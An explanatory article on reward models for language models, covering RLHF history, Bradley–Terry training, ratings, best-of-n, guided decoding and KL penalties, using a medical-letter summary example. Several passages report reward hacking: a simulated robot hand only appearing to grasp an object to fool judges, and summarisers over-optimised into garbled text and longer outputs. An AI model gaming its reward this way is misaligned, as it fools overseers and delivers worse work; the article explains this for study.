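# Task-specific reward models for language models and the data they need

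## What is a task-specific reward model, and why would anyone train one?

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's answer to a request, with higher numbers for better answers. Developers use the scores to steer the language model towards better-scoring answers. A task-specific reward model covers one kind of output, such as summaries or translations, while a general one has to score answers to any request. Reward models spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method OpenAI used for the first version of ChatGPT. In RLHF, the score stands in for the judgement of people who compared answers by hand.

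Suppose a medical practice receives a few hundred letters a week from patients and wants a language model to summarize each one in two sentences for the doctor who decides what is urgent. One patient writes a page and a half. She started new blood-pressure tablets three weeks ago and has been dizzy since, she fell in the kitchen on Sunday, her daughter is visiting, and she would like to move her appointment on the 14th. Most people could tell a good summary of this letter from a bad one in a few seconds, but it is much harder to write a rule that does the same.

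### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

The prompt is the text that goes into the language model, here the letter plus an instruction to summarise it, and the response is the text that comes out. The model builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So even without further training, a language model is a rule that assigns some probability to every possible summary of the letter. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy.

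Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions and scoring the results. Nathan Lambert's textbook, RLHF Book (2026), explains this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for when to switch. At first the switching is random and the temperature goes up and down. Over many rounds, training shifts the policy towards the actions that earned reward.

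In reinforcement learning for a language model, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. The reward is one number, given after the whole response. A response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so training mostly avoids the long chains of cause and effect that make reinforcement learning difficult elsewhere. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average score r(x, y) over the task's prompts x and the policy's own responses y.

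The reward r is hard to compute because no instrument measures the quality of a summary, so a reward model is used to estimate it. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. For the letter above, one response might be "Dizzy since starting new blood-pressure tablets, and fell on Sunday. Asks to move her appointment on the 14th." Another might be "The patient writes about her new tablets and her daughter's visit. She would like a different appointment." A doctor picks the first. The letter, the two summaries and the doctor's choice make up one preference pair.

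### Why not just copy good examples?

An alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use scores. A doctor writes a few thousand example summaries, and training raises the probability of each token in them, given the tokens before it. Nearly every language model goes through some of this training.

Its weakness is that it can penalize a harmless mistake as much as a serious one. Suppose the doctor wrote, "She has been dizzy since starting the new tablets. She fell on Sunday." The penalty for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the doctor's choice. If the model gave "dizzy" a probability of one half and put the rest on "light-headed", the penalty is about 0.69. If it gave "starting" one half and put the rest on "stopping", the penalty is the same. The choice between "dizzy" and "light-headed" is a matter of taste, but writing "stopping" instead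 of "starting" could send a doctor looking for the wrong problem.

Copying also gives the model only one example of an acceptable response. The RLHF Book contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole responses and gives the model examples of both better responses and the kind to avoid.

A second option is to score responses with a formula. The traditional one for summaries is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that a person wrote. In its simplest form, it counts how many of the reference's words appear in the response. This can give a wrong summary a higher score than a good one. The summary "She has been dizzy since stopping the new tablets. She fell on Sunday" contains twelve of the doctor's thirteen words above, even though it is dangerously wrong, while "Light-headedness began with her new tablets. There was a fall at the weekend" is fine but contains only three.

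That example is contrived, but the problem also appears in real data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ROUGE agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from a stronger model, ROUGE agreed with them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a learned reward model agreed 62% of the time. The ceiling for a reward model is well below 100%, since the researchers on that project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

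### From backflips to assistants

People trained machines on human scores for years before they applied the method to language models. The RLHF Book traces the approach back to TAMER, a 2008 system. The modern version dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

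Their method ran three processes at the same time. A policy acted in the simulation and trained on a reward model's predictions. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model was trained on all the choices so far. The contractors who compared the clips had only a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair on average. For the eight robotics tasks, the team collected 700 human choices per run. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were equally useful for learning.

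In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, which worked but produced a clumsier flip. The method failed in another task, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The human judges had approved of what they saw, and the reward model had no other information. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

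Each of these reward models was trained for one task, so the predictor for backflips was no use for a racing game. The first applications to language were also task-specific. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained separate reward models for writing style and for summarisation, and the 2020 summarisation study dealt only with summaries.

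InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was a departure from the task-specific approach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, including question answering, brainstorming, dialogue, extraction and summaries. Open-ended writing made up about 57% of the requests. The method had three steps.

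1. Contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to copy them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained one reward model on the rankings. A ranking of four responses contains 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a single reading of a prompt yields a good deal of data.
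3. The team used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly, on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all.

About 40 contractors did the labelling. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest language model it was used to train. The smaller size was chosen partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the response should contain nothing absent from the input, as with the patients' letters, the InstructGPT models invented material 21% of the time, still an alarming rate for a medical practice, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

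The models are now several generations old, and RLHF has become one of several training stages. But the general assistant reward model comes from this recipe, and so does the question of whether a narrow task needs something else.

### One standard for everything, or one per task

A general reward model can be useful on requests that its builders barely covered. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its training data. A team with hundreds of different uses for a language model is better off using one reward model that roughly works everywhere than building a separate one for each use.

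The drawback of a general reward model is that it applies one idea of what "better" means, and that idea comes from particular people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of hired labellers, which also reflected the researchers' written guidance and the requests that customers sent. A separate group of labellers who had contributed no training data liked the results about equally well, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of forty people. But InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and the team suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. General preferences can also make models wordier, because average users like long, complete answers, according to the RLHF Book. Neither habit is wrong in a general assistant, but both get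 in the way for a doctor sorting two-sentence summaries by urgency.

Recent tests suggest that newer reward models still have this difficulty. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt and checked whether reward models could pick the one that suited a stated preference. The best of 24 current models chose correctly 49.27% of the time. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports that reward models trained only on broadly shared preferences often adjust poorly when a user supplies specific criteria. These results are evidence that one universal standard fits specific preferences badly, but they aren't yet evidence that a reward model trained for the letters would do better, because neither comes from a head-to-head test on a task like that.

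The usual approach is to collect preference pairs for the task and train a reward model on them. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say this is standard because one task calls for brevity and another for detailed explanation, but that it uses a lot of resources and often produces biased scores. They propose a single reward model that takes the scoring criteria as written instructions, so changing the task means changing a paragraph of text.

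A team can also compromise by adapting a broadly trained reward model with a modest number of comparisons from the task. In *GRAM* (2025), a general model adapted on 3,000 summarisation comparisons performed about as well on summaries as one trained on 92,000. The adapted model is still task-specific because its final training is on what counts as good for one kind of output.

The case for training a task-specific reward model is strongest when the task comes up often, has a standard that general users don't share, and is easier to judge than to specify. The letters meet all three conditions. It is still unclear whether the practice has to pay for human comparisons to train one.

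### Where the score for the letters could come from

Human comparisons are only one possible source of reward. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, Wu (2025) separates human feedback from automated feedback, which can come from several sources: language models that critique their own output, other models acting as judges, fixed rules, knowledge sources, and tools such as compilers. Wu allows "reward model" to cover all of these in a broad sense, but by default uses the term for a model trained to evaluate outputs, so a rule that counts sentences supplies a reward but is not a reward model in this narrower sense.

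Every option starts from the same stock of real letters, which the practice has permission to use. The options differ in what else someone must supply.

With human comparisons, the language model writes two or more summaries of each letter, and doctors or nurses choose the better one. This takes their time, and they need written guidance so that they all judge by the same criteria. For example, someone has to decide before labelling begins whether a summary that mentions the fall but omits the appointment is better than one that includes both but gets the date wrong. Otherwise, the labels will be inconsistent.

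With AI labels, the pairs stay the same, but another language model, the judge, reads the letter and both summaries and picks one. The guidance becomes the judge's prompt. The practice would probably also want its own doctors to label a small set of pairs, to check how often the judge agrees with them.

An automatic check uses a program instead of asking someone to choose between summaries. A simple program can confirm that a summary has two sentences and that every date and medicine in it also appears in the letter. To confirm that the summary contains what it should, the program needs an answer key. Someone has to prepare this key for each letter by listing the few facts that the summary must include, such as "new tablets", "dizziness" and "fall on Sunday".

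Using a rubric, or a list of written criteria, is closer to how a senior doctor might train a new receptionist. A summary of a patient's letter might earn five points for mentioning any new symptom, five for naming the right medicine, three for stating what the patient is asking for, and five for adding nothing that the letter doesn't contain. A judge model marks each summary against the list, and the total becomes the reward. The data is the list and its weights, with either one list for all letters or a separate one for each.

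The last possibility uses only the practice's letters, with no labels, keys or criteria. The score comes from the language model's own behaviour, for instance from how much ten summaries of the same letter agree on what happened to the patient.

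## How is a reward model trained from human comparisons?

If the practice has its doctors choose between summaries, it then has to use their few thousand choices to train a model that can score any summary, including ones no doctor has read. The usual method has changed little since 2020.

### From choices to scores

Both summaries in a pair can come from the same language model, because it picks tokens partly at random and rarely writes the same summary twice.

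Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, which can already read English. They usually replace its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a layer that has a single output, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. As the model reads the letter and then the summary, it produces a list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the list has 4,096 entries. The new layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. It normally uses the hidden state of the last token, because each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that point, and only the last one reflects the whole summary.

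The new layer starts with random weights, so the first scores are noise. To improve them, training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B, for a prompt x, depends only on the difference between the two scores:

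P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead for A gives something close to 1. The penalty for one preference pair, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

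Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty, but computes it from the probability of the doctor's words instead of the doctor's choice.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the summary that mentions the dizziness and the fall, and 0.4 to the vague one about "her new tablets and her daughter's visit". The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a doctor picks the first summary is 0.69. If the doctor picks it, the loss is 0.37. If the doctor picks the vague one, even by mistake, the loss is 1.17.

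| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Loss if the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each training step changes the weights, normally throughout the whole network, to raise the chosen summary's score and lower the rejected one's. The update is scaled by the probability that the model gave to the outcome that contradicts the label, which is 0.31 for the pair above, or 0.69 with the label reversed. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore hardly affect it, but a wrong label on an easy pair does a lot of damage because it causes a nearly full-strength update in the wrong direction. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), the most common practice is to go through the pairs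 only once, because repeated passes make the model memorise them.

### A score of 1.2 means nothing on its own

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 0.8, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The constant can also differ from one letter to the next. For any c(x) that depends only on the letter x, r(x, y) + c(x) fits the doctors' choices exactly as well as r(x, y), because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about constants that depend on the prompt.

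This matters if the practice wants to use the scores for something else, such as choosing the day's lowest-scoring summaries for a doctor to check. A score of 1.2 for the summary of the dizziness letter and 3.0 for the summary of a repeat prescription request don't show that the second summary is better, since no doctor ever compared summaries of two different letters. The scores may still be somewhat comparable across letters, because one network produces them all, but nothing in the training data guarantees it.

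Developers often shift the scores after training to set a convenient zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries in their data averaged 0. This makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't change any differences between prompts because it subtracts the same constant from every score.

The gap between two responses' scores on the same prompt gives the odds that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 0.8 corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1. The model also assumes that gaps add up, so if summary A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, A should beat C 83% of the time. Real people may not be that consistent, and groups of people are less so. If half the doctors want every summary to mention the appointment and the other half find it a distraction, the model gives the versions with and without it about equal scores, as it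 would if nobody could tell them apart. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to single scores for this reason. They instead generate many possible scores for one response, so that a split among the judges can appear as two clusters.

### The Reddit summaries

The summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues illustrates the whole process on one task, summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit users often add a short summary to their posts, labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and the study used these as reference summaries. The team kept only posts whose reference had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of summary length.

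In OpenAI's previous project, labellers had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a more careful process. OpenAI paid about 80 contractors an hourly wage, gave them a shared chat room, and discussed disagreements with them in one-to-one calls. Contractors first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The training loss used only which summary they preferred, not how confident they were. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label.

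The labels were noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a test subset, and with one another 72% of the time across the training data. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the cases, so a good part of the noise came from judgement calls that discussion could settle. A majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeller. The team still collected only one label for most pairs so that it could label more pairs. Dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and dropping the less reliable labellers didn't help.

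The reward model started as a copy of the summariser trained to imitate the reference summaries, with a new scoring layer on top. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to get high scores from the reward model, penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%.

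Some of that gain came from length. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. To correct for this, the team fitted a formula that predicted each human choice from which model wrote the summary and how the two lengths compared, then used it to estimate the preference rate at equal lengths. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained.

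The same 6.7-billion-parameter model also summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles well without any further training. Labellers rated its summaries 5.25 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.41 for a model of the same size that had imitated Reddit summaries and 5.4 for one that had imitated news summaries. Its summaries were a little over half as long as the news-trained model's. The human-written news references averaged 5.54, which is not a high standard, since the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. Many of the references left out a key point or contained facts that weren't in the article.

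The study also tested how the sizes of the dataset and the reward model affect accuracy, using seven reward models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds a little over three points. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller.

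Training on comparisons beat imitating summaries that Reddit users had written without much effort. The team didn't test whether it would also beat imitating careful summaries by paid writers, because of the cost of spending the same labelling budget on them.

### Pushing the score too far

The reward models learned some unwanted biases. When labellers' edits both improved and shortened a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a reference summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end. This is probably because more than half of the posts in the dataset came from a relationships forum, where people often ask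 that question.

Small faults like these matter more when a policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, allowing each to move further from its starting point than the last. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. As the policies were given more freedom, their summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted scores kept rising.

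The most over-optimised summaries conveyed the rough gist of the posts but were so badly written that no labeller would have chosen them. In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of quite different posts used the same phrases, and several ended with "pls halp".

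OpenAI's explanation is that the reward model was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Nobody had compared a summary like the gymnastics one with a normal one, so the reward model had not learned to score it low. When the team optimised for the word-overlap formula ROUGE instead, the same problem was worse, with quality peaking sooner and at a much lower level.

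### Rankings and ratings

Once a doctor has read a long letter, they may as well rank more than two summaries of it. Each pair in the ranking can then serve as a training comparison, as in InstructGPT. But the pairs aren't independent, because they share a prompt and reuse the same responses. Shuffling them into the data as separate examples makes the reward model overfit, so Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. Lambert also describes the Plackett–Luce model, which handles the whole ranking at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. For three summaries with scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the chance that the first is ranked top is 0.61 and the chance that the second then beats the third is 0.71, so the chance of that exact ranking is about 0.44. With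 only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Doctors can instead give each summary an absolute rating, say from 1 to 5. Unlike a choice between two summaries, ratings can show that both are terrible. But every doctor must mean the same thing by a 3, and apply it consistently over time. Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons for training and ratings only for evaluation, including on news articles, where the models' summaries differed so much in length that direct comparison was difficult.

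Developers who do collect ratings often keep only which response was rated higher. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use more of this information by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss. In Lambert's example, responses rated 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. The loss then stays high until the reward model's two scores are well over 3 apart. With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, it would be 2.31 instead of 0.37. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

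Ratings are more useful when each one covers a separate quality. Wang, He and colleagues trained one version of their model on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and another on 273,000 preference pairs. For the practice, separate ratings for accuracy and coverage would at least show why a summary scored badly, though someone would still have to decide how to combine the ratings.

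### Reward models that write before they judge

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write, so it can give reasons for its judgment, while a scalar reward model outputs only a single number. It reads the letter and two summaries, usually writes a short critique of each summary, and ends with a verdict such as "A". Some developers prompt an existing model to do this. Others train the model on preference pairs, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the human label and 0 when it doesn't, which can require the same human comparisons as training a scalar model.

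A model's critique can be flawed even when its verdict is correct, because with only two possible verdicts, the model can often be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with ones that people had written for the same pairs. Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. These figures are rough, because another language model decided which critiques were flawed and the researchers checked its decisions on only 49 examples. Adding a reward for resembling the human critique also made the verdicts more accurate, but it requires people to write critiques.

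The same paper credits generative models with higher accuracy and robustness, while Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models in tests. This disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a judge that scores higher on a test doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of generative judge for short stories, one that reasoned first and one that answered only "A" or "B". The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the answer-only judges produced the better story-writing policy in seven of eight matched settings. Among the reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a stronger policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

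The experiment is seriously limited because the third model, which decided which policies were better, was also an answer-only judge from the same model family and may have shared the other answer-only judges' biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the answer-only side won only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better policy opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The study is a good reason to choose a reward model by the policy it produces, but it is weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse.

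*RRC* (2026) lists scalar and generative models as the two mainstream types of reward model, and the Bradley–Terry loss remains the standard way to train the scalar ones. Scalar models have lasted partly because they take less compute. A generative judge has to write 28 verdicts to compare every pair among eight summaries of a letter, whereas a scalar model produces eight numbers. Researchers are trying to reduce this difference. *IRPM* (2026) trains generative models to score one response at a time, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two types.

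In recent training reports, reward models play a fairly narrow role. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of reinforcement learning in which most rewards depend on whether an answer is right or wrong. Only the last stage, which shapes general behaviour, uses a reward model's score. The Mellum 2 developers trained no reward model because a program could check the answer to every prompt they used (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of collecting new human labels. It adds a penalty for length, and it runs the stage that uses the reward model last to give the policy less time to exploit the model's mistakes. It also leaves out prompts with complicated instructions, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether a response had followed them.

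## How does a reward model steer a language model?

Once the practice has a reward model, the simplest way to use it is to score several summaries from the unchanged language model and choose the best. More invasive methods use the scores to guide the language model as it writes, or to retrain it so that it writes better summaries on the first try.

### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n summaries of the same letter, the reward model scores each one, and the doctor sees only the one with the highest score. With n = 16 and 300 letters a week, the language model writes 4,800 summaries and the practice discards 4,500 of them. This costs very little for two-sentence summaries, but it would be expensive for long reports or a service with millions of users.

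Neither model's weights change, but the selection creates a new policy because high-scoring summaries now reach the doctor more often. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the original is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response from the new policy has a ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, measured in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If every response from the new policy is twice as likely as it was before, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

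For best-of-n, the standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The work grows in proportion to n, while the policy moves more and more slowly.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Suppose the language model can write just two summaries of a letter, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores one higher. With 16 tries, the worse summary is returned only if every try produces it, which happens once in 65,536 times. The better summary's probability has still only about doubled, so the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, and increasing n further can't raise it above that. The formula is nearly right when the language model is unlikely to write the same response twice in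 n tries, which is safe to assume for essays but less so for very short summaries.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n responses beats a single ordinary response at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16, so most of the benefit comes from the first few responses. A win here means a higher score from the reward model, and a doctor might prefer the other response.

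### Guided decoding

Best-of-n generates every summary in full before the reward model scores it, even one that goes wrong in its fourth word. Guided decoding uses the reward model earlier, while the language model is still writing. At each step, the language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. Guided decoding changes these logits before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities.

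Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, did this with a small reward model. Their method, RAD, repeats four steps for every token.

1. The language model supplies its most likely next tokens, for example the top 20, with their logits.
2. The reward model reads the text so far with each candidate added, and gives each version a score between 0 and 1.
3. The method multiplies each score by a steering weight w and adds the result to that candidate's logit.
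4. Softmax turns the new logits into probabilities, and the method picks a token at random according to them.

Adding w times the score to a token's logit multiplies the token's probability by e^(w × score), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the language model has written "She has been dizzy since" and gives "starting" and "stopping" a probability of one half each. If the reward model scores the text 0.8 with "starting" and 0.5 with "stopping", the probability of "starting" rises to 57% when w = 1 and to 95% when w = 10.

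To reduce toxic language, Deng and Raffel trained RAD's reward model on two million online comments instead of preference pairs. Each comment had a human toxicity label between 0 and 1. Because the model would have to score unfinished text, they compared its prediction with the label after every token of the comment, giving later tokens more weight.

The reward model also processes text in one direction, so it can store its earlier computations and process only the new token for each candidate. For a 50-token summary with 20 candidates per step, that means processing about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 25,500 if it reprocessed the summary so far for every candidate.

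With this saving, RAD increased the computation needed to run LLaMA 65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, by only about 3%. With the much smaller GPT-2 Large, writing with RAD took 3.4 times as much computation as writing without it. The 3% figure depends on a reward model with only 124 million parameters. Recognising an insult is much easier than checking a summary against a letter, so the practice would probably need a larger reward model and a larger budget.

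RAD makes 20 reward-model calls per token, one for each candidate. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, cut this to one. Their reward model reads the text so far once, then predicts a baseline score and how much each possible next token would change it. This design can't represent some complicated patterns, such as which surnames are acceptable after each of many first names, but the toxicity and sentiment data didn't require them. The faster version was somewhat weaker at the same setting. With nearly equal fluency, 1.9% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 0.5% for the original RAD.

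### Scoring a summary that isn't finished

A reward model trained on pairs of complete summaries can be unreliable for guiding a language model partway through a summary. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this problem in earlier guided decoding methods. For example, the reward model may give "She has been dizzy since" a low score because it is incomplete, even though it is a promising start. It is more useful to estimate the average score the finished summary would get if the language model continued from there. In reinforcement learning, this average is called the value of the unfinished text.

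Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a separate model to predict this value. They used it to adjust individual tokens, as RAD does, and to choose between longer blocks of text. In the block version, the language model writes several continuations of up to 32 tokens, the value model picks the best, and the language model continues from there. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among six continuations per block worked about as well as best-of-50.

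On harder goals, the block method did worse than best-of-n, both for helpful and harmless dialogue and for Reddit summaries. The value model may have been the reason. On the dialogue data, it agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied its training scores. But the value model had a practical advantage, because Mudgal and colleagues could attach it to a different language model without retraining it.

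More recent work applies the same idea to longer reasoning. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a value model on 2.5 million attempts at reasoning problems, labelled correct, incorrect or unfinished, and uses it to choose between blocks. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of unfinished responses and copies the promising ones more often. The paper reports significant gains on three 7-billion-parameter models without changing any weights. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their standing instructions, saves computation by scoring only the tokens that are already likely.

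Speed is a bigger problem for diffusion language models, which start with a blank response of fixed length and can fill in its tokens in any order. One way to guide them uses the reward model's gradient, the direction in which to change the logits to raise the score. Computing it takes a forward and a backward pass through the reward model for every token. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) found that one gradient could be used for a group of up to eight tokens with little loss, provided that the language model's own probabilities are updated after each token. This cut the time per response from 37.3 seconds to 9.6 in one test and made generation 2.8 to 4.4 times faster across all tests.

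The benefit of the guidance is less clear. Every method in the experiment generated four responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, so the natural baseline is best-of-4 without guidance. FastGuide took about as long as this baseline and scored roughly 0.1 to 0.65 points higher on the reward model that guided it. A separate judge model rated the two methods within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale in all six comparisons, with FastGuide ahead in only two.

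### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, so that one ordinary attempt is more likely to score well. If training maximised the score alone, it would lead to over-optimisation like the Reddit summaries that ended in "pls halp". The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

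π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy it started as, and β is the penalty for each nat of divergence from π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

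This objective has an exact solution, which tilts the original probabilities towards high rewards:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the language model can write three summaries of a letter, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their total, 2.79, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

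| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each letter's scores, but Z(x) cancels it, so it doesn't affect the tilted policy. The size of the gaps between scores does affect it. If the best summary's reward were 20 instead of 2, the tilted policy would choose that summary almost every time, whereas best-of-n would behave as before because it uses only the order of the scores.

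Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible summary. Training can only approach the solution, and some lighter methods can't reach it even in principle. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which freezes the weights and adds a vector to the hidden state just before each token. This method can produce only a limited family of policies, which generally doesn't include the tilted policy.

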